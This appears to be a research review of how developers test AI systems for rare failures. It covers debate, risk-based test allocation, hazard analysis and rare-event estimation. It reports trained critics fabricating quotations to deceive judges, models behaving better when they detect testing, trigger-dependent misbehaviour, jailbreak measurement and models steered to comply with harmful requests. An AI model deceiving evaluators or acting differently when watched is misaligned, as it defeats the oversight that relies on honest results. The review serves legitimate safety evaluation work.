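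The usual prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge, though the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

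A judge that the critic often fools can still give the solver a useful reward. Suppose false objections lead the judge to reject 60% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. A correct answer still earns four times as much reward as a wrong one on average. This may explain a result from another group, cited by Kenton and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The critic would still be learning to deceive, which matters if developers use the same model for both roles, as Kenton and colleagues did.

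Debate can close a loophole only if the judge recognises the problem once someone points it out. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a critic with the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made only slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge. They suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict or too inconsistent. Human judges may do better, given the result reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

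Questions without a verifiable answer are harder still, because nobody can measure whether the judge is improving. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied debates on such subjective questions, and its finding gives some hope that sincere debaters have an advantage. But a sincere debater can still be wrong, and its persuasiveness would then make the judge's error worse.

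## Choosing which situations to test most heavily

Debate may help developers judge each answer more reliably, but they still have to choose which situations to examine. Nayebi recommends concentrating on safety-critical slices of the state space, where a failure would do serious harm, rather than covering the whole space evenly. For a coding agent, one slice might be every situation in which it is about to delete data that has no backup.

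### What zero failures prove

Testers who see no failures in n independent tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 100,000 clean tests give a bound of about 3 failures per 100,000 uses. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the bound is 0.1% for all patients, but if only 60 were over 80, the bound for that age group is 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm. If the people grading an AI system's answers notice only half of its failures, a clean record shows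 only that the failure rate is below 6/n.

Suppose developers can run 100,000 tests, and a dangerous slice makes up 0.1% of use. The table compares two ways of dividing the tests, assuming the system passes all of them.

| | Uniform testing | Half the tests in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the slice | 100 | 50,000 |
| Bound on the failure rate in the slice | 3% | 0.006% |
| Bound on the failure rate elsewhere | 0.003% | 0.006% |
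| Most failures in the slice, per billion uses | 30,000 | 60 |
| Most failures elsewhere, per billion uses | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Moving the tests makes the bound in the slice 500 times tighter and only doubles the bound elsewhere. Uniform testing would still be better if all failures were equally bad, because it limits the total to about 30,000 failures. But all 30,000 could be in the slice, so moving the tests reduces the greatest total harm the bounds allow once a failure there is more than about twice as bad as an ordinary one. If a failure in the slice is 1,000 times as bad, that harm falls from the equivalent of 30 million ordinary failures to 120,000.

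These bounds hold only if the tests resemble real use within the slice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so 100,000 random messages would include only about 50. OpenAI instead used more than 1,000 conversations on suicide and self-harm, selected because they were likely to go wrong. An updated version of GPT-5 responded as desired in 91% of them, and the previous version in 77%. Hard cases like these are good for finding faults and comparing versions but, as OpenAI points out, their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Bounding the failure rate in the slice would require a separate, representative sample.

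### Finding the slices

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries look for hazards before anything has gone wrong. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, recommends one of their methods, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to AI developers. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid. They then identify hazards, which are system states or sets of conditions that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Finally, they check whether each action that controls the system could cause a hazard if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short.

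For the coding agent, a loss might be the destruction of a customer's records, and a hazard might be that the agent can write to the only copy. The agent could cause the loss by deleting the original before a backup finishes, or by continuing after the backup reports an error. Testers can set up both situations directly, even if they are rare in ordinary use. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

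Analysts must then decide which hazards matter most. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for precise estimates. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) considers severity, exposure and controllability, as car makers do. Controllability matters because a mistake that a user can undo needs less testing than an equally serious one that nobody can stop.

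Past incidents can reveal slices too, even if they didn't involve misaligned AI. The same review describes two such incidents. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both suggest testing an agent heavily whenever it can change a live system faster than people can react.

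Disagreement between models helps testers find situations where the right behaviour is unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. They scored how strongly each of 12 models' answers favoured each value, and used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. Then they checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. All five answers broke the rules, or arguably did, in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Finding 50 such cases would take about 4,500 random scenarios, but about 1,000 with strong disagreement.

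The judges were three models, one of which was among the five being checked, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Zhang and colleagues found that many of their disagreements came from different readings of the rules, so developers can use these cases to see which rules to clarify. However, models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and a search for disagreement would miss it. Disagreement also doesn't measure the size of the harm, so it works better as a supplement to hazard analysis than as a replacement.

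### Measuring how critical a situation is

Only a few decisions in a long task may matter much. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2025) measured this for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The agent chose its next action repeatedly from each of 294 states, and the standard deviation of the final reward across those choices was called the state's criticality. The choice made almost no difference in over half of the states, but in about 10% the standard deviation was above 0.4. If the reward is 0 or 1, this means that success and failure each followed more than a fifth of the choices.

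This measure can miss a confident mistake. An agent that always deletes the only copy of a file shows no variation in its choices, so the state appears uncritical. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) replace the agent's next few actions with random ones and measure the expected loss of reward, rather than relying on the agent's own choices. In the game Pong, a random move does no harm while the ball is far away but can lose a point when the ball is close.

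Measuring this loss requires replaying the game many times from the same moment, which is too slow for live use. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate it from a quick measure, such as how much more probable the agent's favourite action is than its least favourite. They then calculate a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent could take with about 95% confidence that the expected loss stays within a chosen limit. In the shooting game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of one agent's losses, far more than a random 5% would be expected to contain, but still less than half.

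Both measures depend on the reward, so they can miss what it leaves out. For example, *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) instructs the reviewer of a customer-service agent to label a step critical only if it carries out, or is necessary for, something the reward checks. If the reward checked only whether the customer received a refund, a message revealing another customer's address would not count as critical. Such labels are useful for improving performance on the reward, but they can't be relied on to find harm that the reward doesn't check for.

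Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, define criticality by potential harm instead. A model gives each action a score from 0 to 1, and the agent asks a person for permission whenever the score exceeds a threshold. They propose training the model on people's ratings of actions in one setting, such as a home. Scoring criticality is easier than judging right and wrong because false alarms are acceptable. For example, the model can flag "Add some detergent to the laundry!" because detergent is dangerous elsewhere, such as in a salad.

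Missed dangers are more serious, and simple rules about words will miss some. "Put the baby on the balcony!" contains no dangerous verb or object, but could be deadly in freezing weather. Spielberg and Azaria suggest that the owner list people and things so valuable that the agent must always ask before doing anything with them. They also suggest setting the threshold so that the agent asks about, say, 95% of the actions for which people want it to ask. It would then carry out the other 5% without asking. When the owner notices a missed case, such as putting the cat in the fridge, the agent can add "cat" to the list, but the harm may already have been done.

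### A driving test for values

Many critical situations test the same thing, so testing all of them can waste effort. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of questions that can certify an agent as aligned, much as a driving test certifies a driver. They call a policy ε-aligned if, from every state, its value under the human's reward function is within ε of the best possible. The test must also keep both the probability of passing a misaligned policy and the probability of failing an aligned one below chosen limits.

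In one example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal. The human's reward gives 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 point for each ordinary cell crossed and 50 for each water cell. The tester assumes that the robot maximises some reward of the same form, but doesn't know what values it puts on the three kinds of cell. The tester needs to ask only whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and whether it prefers ordinary cells to water. Each answer rules out every combination of values on one side of a plane. If the robot has both preferences, then under any remaining combination, every route that is best for the robot is also best for the human.

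Brown and colleagues prove that when the agent is rational and its reward is a weighted sum of features that the human's reward also uses, a tester can achieve exact certification by asking about the agent's rewards or its preferences between courses of action. Watching what the agent does in individual states is never enough for exact certification, because it might act differently the next time. Asking only in critical states took many more questions than the other methods, because many of those states were important for the same reason.

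In a driving simulation with a simulated human, one test classified every agent correctly using six questions selected from 100 that the human had answered. A pilot study with real people's answers produced a test that was 72% accurate. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to test for ε-alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward. But the tester must see the agent's entire policy in both, so if there are a billion states, the tester needs to know what the agent would do in each of them.

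Six questions can be enough only because the assumptions let the tester infer how the agent will behave in untested situations. Nobody has a short list of features that determines what a language model will do, and its stated preferences may not match its actions. Without a reliable way to extrapolate, testers have to use the 3/n rule.

### A budget for each slice

Nayebi suggests giving each slice its own ε and δ, but doesn't say how to set them. In Nayebi's model, ε limits how far two agents' assessments may differ. For testing, developers can use ε as the highest acceptable failure rate in a slice, and δ as the highest acceptable chance that a system exceeding this rate passes. If developers expect U uses in the slice, each failure does harm h, and they will accept a total harm of H there, then

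ε = H / (U × h).

The system must pass about ln(1/δ)/ε tests without a failure, which is about 3/ε when δ is 5%. Suppose developers count an ordinary mistake as one unit of harm and accept 100,000 units in each slice per billion uses of the system. The harm values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Slice | Uses per billion | Harm per failure | ε | δ | Tests to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
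| Ordinary use | almost all | 1 | 0.01% | 5% | 30,000 |
| Deleting data without a backup | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 46,000 |
| Changing a live payment system | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 690,000 |

Deletions without a backup are 1,000 times rarer than ordinary use but 1,000 times more harmful when they fail, so ε is the same for both. The payment system needs far more tests than most developers could run. Developers could instead require human approval for every change to it, accept more risk, or use methods that estimate failure rates below 1/n.

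Tightening δ adds far fewer tests than tightening ε. Nayebi's proof of agreement divides the total δ equally among the objectives, and testers can do the same with slices. To keep the chance of any wrong pass below 5% across 100 slices, they would set δ at 0.05% in each, which takes 7.6/ε tests per slice instead of the 3/ε needed at 5%. Halving ε doubles the number of tests.

If the total number of tests is fixed, developers can minimise the greatest harm that the bounds allow by making the number of tests in each slice proportional to the square root of U × h. In the earlier example, where the slice has 0.1% of use and failures there are 1,000 times as bad, this puts half the tests in the slice. Errors in the estimate of harm distort this split. If the estimate for the slice is 100 times too low, the slice gets a tenth as many tests relative to the rest.

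### Where the strategy can fail

A slice that nobody thought of gets no tests of its own, so developers should keep some of their tests random. Grushin and colleagues do something similar when they calibrate their quick measure, choosing some moments to cover its full range and others at random from normal play. Otherwise, they would see too few cases where the measure is low but the danger is high.

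If 20,000 random tests produce no failures, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.015%. Those tests would have only a 2% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million catastrophe. Making all 100,000 tests random would raise that chance only to 9.5%, so concentrating most of them on chosen slices gives up at most 7.5 percentage points. Random tests can also help estimate what share of serious failures the list of slices misses. If they find 40 serious failures and ten are outside every listed slice, the list probably misses about a quarter of such failures.

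Developers may also draw a slice's boundaries so that their system passes. Suppose a system fails in 0.05% of deletions without a backup, five times the limit in the table. If the developers widen the slice to include nine harmless deletions for every dangerous one, the failure rate drops to 0.005% and the system meets the limit. They can also keep testing new versions until one passes. If each of 20 slightly different versions is just over the limit and has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Setting the boundaries and the number of attempts before testing begins prevents both.

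Even honest developers can leave gaps, which is one reason for outside review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examined a safety case arguing that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found that the case never defined severe harm. Google DeepMind's risk categories also left out harm from misuse and misalignment combined. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether this included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers recommend that outsiders analyze for themselves how harm could arise and compare their analysis with the developer's, since developers have an interest in finding their own systems safe.

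Results from heavily tested situations can become a poor guide to how the system behaves in real use. If developers train the system on the failures they find, it may learn just those cases, so the developers need fresh tests afterwards. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Tests drawn at random from real use help with both problems because they are harder to anticipate.

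The way people use a model can also change after release. If deletions without a backup rise from 0.1% to 1% of use, an upper bound of 0.006% on their failure rate allows up to 600 failures per billion uses instead of 60. Separate bounds for each slice make this easy to recalculate, whereas a single failure rate for all use applies only to the old mix. The recalculation still assumes that the situations within the slice have not changed much. The review of the Gemini safety case therefore recommends that developers state how long their case is valid and what observations would invalidate it. The list of slices also has to change. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI added emotional reliance on AI and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models.

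## Estimating failures too rare to find by random testing

In the live payment system example, developers need 690,000 tests without a failure just to show that fewer than one change in 100,000 goes wrong. Measuring a rate that low takes even more tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that statisticians face the same problem with aircraft accidents and faults in mass-produced goods. Physicists and engineers have developed ways to make rare events common in a test and then correct the estimate for this.

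*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard tests of reinforcement learning agents are so inefficient at detecting rare catastrophes that they "can create a false sense of safety". It recommended adversarial testing, which deliberately searches for failures. Finding a failure proves that it can happen but doesn't show how often it will, and researchers have only recently begun to estimate how often language models fail in these rare ways.

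### What plain sampling costs

If a system fails with probability p, n random runs produce np failures on average. For a rare failure, the count varies by about √(np) between sets of runs, so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). Reducing the error to 10% requires 100 failures, and therefore 100/p runs. If p is one in a million and each run takes an agent an hour, those 100 million runs take more than 11,000 years of computing.

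With fewer runs, the estimate is almost always wrong, even though it is right on average. Suppose 1,000 developers each test this system 1,000 times. Typically, 999 of them will see no failures and estimate the rate as zero, while one will see a single failure and estimate it as one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times too high. The average of their estimates is exactly right, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. Many of the methods below are also unbiased, but that doesn't make any single estimate reliable.

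### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers run an altered version of the system that fails more often, and give each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original system produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered version does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. After n runs of the altered version, the estimated failure rate of the original is

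(1/n) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all n outputs.

Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every token they write, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole output.

Suppose a customer-service model insults the user in one run in a million, and the altered version does so in half of its runs. Each insult then has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. In 100 runs of the altered version, testers will see about 50 insults, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.000002/100, or one in a million. The relative error is about 10%. Random testing of the original model would need 100 million runs to be as accurate.

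This works only if the altered version fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original model also reveals a password in nine runs in a million, for a true failure rate of ten in a million. If the altered version never reveals passwords, the estimate stays near one in a million however many runs the testers make, and the results give no sign of the error. If the altered version reveals a password once in a million runs, the estimate is unbiased again, but a tester who makes 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of seeing no leak and still reporting about one in a million. If a leak does occur, its weight is 9 and the estimate jumps to about 0.9%, or 900 times the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage.

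Long outputs make the problem worse, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the altered version does, the output's weight is about 21,000.

### Deliberately unsafe versions of a model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how much harmful behavior can be missed by checking only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without using any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

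| Model | Single most predictable answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To measure these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model. They found the direction in the model's activations that separates refusing from complying, and pushed the activations toward complying while the model generated its answer. A stronger push makes harmful answers more common but less like those the original model would produce, so they used a tenth of the requests to find a good strength. They could also mix in some of the original model's probabilities at each token, so that any answer the original might produce remained possible, or use the original model for everything after the first few tokens.

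They then compared estimates from 1,000 samples of the unsafe version with brute-force estimates from 10,000 samples of the original. The two generally agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. It also did at least as well as plain sampling at measuring how often two models flattered users or made things up, and its advantage was largest where these behaviours were rarest.

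The check becomes weak for rare failures, where the method would be most useful. In 10,000 samples, a one-in-1,000 failure occurs about ten times, which leaves a relative error of about 32%, and a one-in-10,000 failure occurs about once. Angell and colleagues also left out the requests for which brute force found no failures, so nobody has checked some of their most striking figures, such as an estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to one question about gender five times in a trillion.

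Yang and colleagues studied rarer events, choosing more than 300 whose probabilities they could also estimate independently, some as low as one in a billion. They retrain the model's parameters, rather than changing its activations, until the event becomes common. A penalty limits how far the retrained model moves from the original, and it adapts when a few outputs with large weights start to dominate the estimate. The training uses a measure of how close the model is to producing the event, so it can start without any examples of failure. Angell and colleagues, by contrast, need some harmful answers to build and tune their unsafe versions, and these can be hard to collect because they are rare.

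For a family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. Its estimates were only modestly precise. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small early language model, 95% of repeated estimates of the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. That is enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, which may be all a developer needs to decide whether to release a model. The larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking hundreds of estimates takes so much sampling.

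Yang and colleagues also tried a method from statistical physics, used in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. The method repeatedly makes small changes to an output and uses a score to decide which to keep. It never produced events rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues attribute this to isolated failures that small changes cannot reach.

### Extrapolating from the unsafe version

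Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate from common failures instead of using weights. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, with those of a copy that no longer tends to refuse. Let α be the original model's share of the blend. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, and find that the logarithm of this rate falls roughly linearly as α rises. For example, if the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of one in 100,000 for the original model.

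Pernice and Aranguri tested whether the predictions could separate requests that the original model had answered at least once in 100,000 runs from those it had always refused. The method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs and did better than importance sampling. However, this test measures how well the method ranks requests, and a method can rank them well even if all its probabilities are ten times too low. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and might not hold elsewhere. It would fail, for instance, for a behaviour that appears only when the blend is almost entirely the original model.

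### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of less rare events, each of which must happen before the next. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's only copy of some data once in a million runs. Testers might find that it opens the wrong folder in one run in ten, starts deleting files in one in ten of those, and so on through six steps. They can measure each step's probability separately by starting new runs from states saved just after the previous step, then multiply the six to get the probability of the failure.

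With n runs per step and a probability of 0.1 for each step, the squared relative error of each step's estimate is 0.9/(0.1 × n), or 9/n. If the errors are independent, the squared relative errors of the six steps add up to 54/n. An overall error of 10% therefore takes about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,000 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice it takes more runs than this, because runs that start from copies of the same few moments resemble one another.

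Testers don't have to name the steps in advance. In adaptive multilevel splitting, they score each sample by how close it comes to failure, use the scores to choose a threshold, and discard the samples below it. They then copy the rest, randomly change the copies so that they differ, and repeat the process with a higher threshold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to a model's internal activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a similar series of increasingly severe events for models whose internals testers can't access.

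The difficulty is finding a score that rises before the failure happens. A score that is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise has no intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score is the probability of eventually failing, given what the model has written so far. But before the model has written anything, that score is the probability the testers want to estimate. Computing it by brute force means considering every possible continuation, and even GPT-2 can write about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens.

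Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduced for language models, learns an approximation to this ideal score. The model generates many outputs in parallel, and a learned "twist" function scores how promising each unfinished output is. These scores influence the next tokens and determine which outputs to copy or drop. Weights then correct for this steering, as in importance sampling.

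*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that physicists introduced in 1996. It redistributes effort among unfinished outputs from the original model, without the learned function or any altered version of the model. Suppose 1,000 unfinished stories each have a weight of 1/1,000, and ten look more likely than the rest to become failures. The method might draw 500 copies from those ten, which share a total weight of 1%, and keep 500 from the other 990, which share 99%. The model then continues all 1,000 stories, and the estimate is the total weight of those that end as failures. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however they group the stories, although poor groups make it less accurate.

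The researchers tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. For one opening, about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet, they counted a toxic continuation as a failure. Each method could generate 14,336 stories per estimate, and they repeated the estimates with 40 random seeds. The table's row for plain sampling follows from the formula above.

| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation between runs, per million | Runs with an estimate of zero |
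|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 12 | 29 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 14 | 43 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 17 | 37 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity so far | 19 | 48 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then toxicity | 13 | 20 | 2.9% |

All four methods rarely returned an estimate of zero, which is useful in itself because a zero can be falsely reassuring. But only one had a smaller standard deviation than plain sampling, and it was only about twice as efficient. A toxicity score is of little use on the first few words of a story, whereas the model's activations seem to contain early signs of where the story is going. Even the best method's standard deviation was larger than its average estimate, so a developer who ran it once could get an estimate far from the true value.

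The brute-force reference, 12.4 per million, comes from about a million stories, of which only 13 were toxic, so its relative error is about 28%. That is too large to tell whether an average of 13 per million is closer to the truth than 14. The comparison also uses the 2024 version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, not the adaptive multilevel version that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026.

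Another experiment shows what happens when an altered model misses some failures. Using a different story opening, Liu and colleagues generated samples and then lowered the toxicity threshold, so that more stories counted as failures. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' method had steered towards the most toxic stories, and at the lowest threshold their estimates were about 60% too low. The weighted ensemble, which had drawn all its samples from the original model, was off by 1% to 14%. Developers often revise what they count as harmful, so being able to reuse old samples is a practical advantage.

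### Splitting with a learned measure of danger

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made score with one learned from examples. The method represents each input or output as a point in a network's internal space. It uses labelled examples of normal behaviour and failure to build a "ruler", which scores how close a new point is to the failures. Splitting then moves through levels of increasing score and keeps about a tenth of the samples at each one.

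The first test of SCARCE used an image classifier that can misread handwritten digits when the images are slightly altered. Brute-force testing of a million altered images for each of 100 digits gave an average failure rate of 0.403%. Five versions of SCARCE, each using a different score, gave estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, while an older splitting method gave 0.964%. SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than the older method's, although it used about 50% more samples. The experiment shows that a learned score can be accurate, but it hardly tests SCARCE on rare events, because at a failure rate of 0.4% plain sampling needs only about 25,000 runs for an error of 10%.

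Wang and colleagues then turned to jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. One language model attacked Llama-3.1-8B for up to 20 turns, and another judged whether the answers were unsafe. Because the ruler doesn't match the judge's verdicts exactly, they estimate how often the ruler raises an alarm and then correct the result:

jailbreak rate = alarm rate × precision/recall,

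where precision is the share of alarms that are real jailbreaks and recall is the share of jailbreaks that raise an alarm. With a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, the jailbreak rate is twice the alarm rate.

The estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average, but the reference was uncertain by about 28%. The researchers also calculated the reference rather than counting rare events. They multiplied the attacks' success rate, 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among all users. With one attacker in 1,000 users, this gives 50 to 250 jailbreaks per million. Jailbreaks are therefore rare in the reference mostly because the researchers assumed that few users are attackers and that harmful answers to ordinary users are negligible.

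The correction also depends on the kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues applied SCARCE to a different style of jailbreak, measuring precision and recall again reduced the error from about 42% to 2.9%. Measuring them again requires labelled examples of the new attack, which a developer won't have for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

Under conditions that Wang and colleagues found to hold in their experiments, there is at most a 5% chance that SCARCE's estimate is ever more than 20 times too high. This guarantee holds even if testers stop early. But developers who want to know whether a system is safe need the opposite guarantee, that the estimate is not far too low.

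### Failures that nobody can trigger

All the methods so far except extrapolation have to produce the failure at least once. This may be impossible if a model misbehaves only when it receives a signal that testers cannot reproduce. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is concerned about models that behave well in training and badly once they detect that people are relying on them. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* therefore investigates how to estimate the probability of a failure from a model's internal activations, without needing an example of it.

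Understanding how a system produces its outputs can make it possible to estimate the probability of an output that no practical search would find. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. There is no known practical way to find an input that gives a chosen code, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the estimated probability of any particular one is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

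The experiments in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* were much simpler. The researchers drew random inputs from eight precisely defined distributions and estimated how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one, with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about as much computation as running the model on 65,000 inputs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero. The researchers got the true values by sampling many more inputs.

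One of the internal methods, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts and combines each input's first part with every input's second part, as if they were independent. With 65,000 inputs, this makes more than 4 billion artificial combinations, some of which may lead to the rare token even if no real input did. A cruder method fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score, and estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

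Quadratic logit decomposition did better than plain sampling but worse than two kinds of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favour the rare token. The bell curve barely helped. ARC still prefers to work on internal methods because of cases like the hash, where importance sampling would find nothing. But the experiments provide little evidence about such cases, because they only included failures that brute force could trigger. Otherwise there would have been no true value to compare the estimates with.

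The models also had one, two or four layers, the failure was a single output token, and the input tokens were independent of each other. ARC acknowledges that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token, and that the serious cases probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

ARC also suggests training a model to lower its own estimated failure rate, which wouldn't require any examples of failure. The estimate would then be a proxy reward, and as with other proxies, training could exploit its errors. For example, quadratic logit decomposition assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, so training could make them depend on each other in a way that lowers the estimate without changing the true failure rate.

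### From a small test to a large deployment

A model's failure rate on one request is a poor predictor of its failure rate on others. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them better at drawing out harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. Developers who test a few thousand requests therefore need to know the highest failure rate to expect among a few million.

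In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that helps to predict this. They estimate the failure probability of each test request and track how the highest ones rise as they add requests. With each tenfold increase in requests, the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks by roughly the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 requests fails once in 10⁶ runs and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which gives failure probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

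Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest failure probabilities in a test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the failure probability of the worst single request for a range of test and deployment sizes. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to transformed probabilities from the whole test set, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

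To save computation, most of these experiments calculated the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence or keyword, rather than any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues offer their importance sampling estimates as a better input to such forecasts. They take the share of test requests whose failure probability is above some limit, and use it to calculate the chance that a new set includes at least one such request. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the set at random, so most requests in the 70% were rewordings of questions that also appeared in the 30%.

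Both forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. If users or attackers change their approach, the trend may not account for the worst request.

### What an estimate needs

Developers can rely on an estimate of how often a rare failure occurs only if they know which distribution of inputs it covers. Angell et al. and Yang et al. measure the failure rate for one fixed input at a time. To turn this into a rate for a whole service, a developer must know how often users send each kind of request. For a conversation, the developer also needs a model of how users reply.

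Rare-event methods also need a failure detector that makes very few mistakes. Suppose a system fails once in a million runs and the detector flags one harmless output in 10,000. Even a perfect sampling method will then estimate about 101 failures per million runs, roughly 100 times the true rate. People can correct this by reading a sample of the flagged outputs, which rare-event methods produce in large numbers. Failures that the detector misses are harder to notice. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, the estimate omits that kind, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system might produce exactly that kind.

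Finally, the method's estimates need to be compared with brute-force testing, which is feasible only for failures that are not too rare. A method that works at one in 10,000 may fail at one in 100 million, where the model might go wrong in different ways. Developers can still catch some serious underestimates with relatively few runs. If a method puts the failure rate at one in 100 million, 100,000 ordinary runs have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure, so even one would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low. Finding no failures would be much weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because that result is compatible with a rate up to 3,000 times the estimate.

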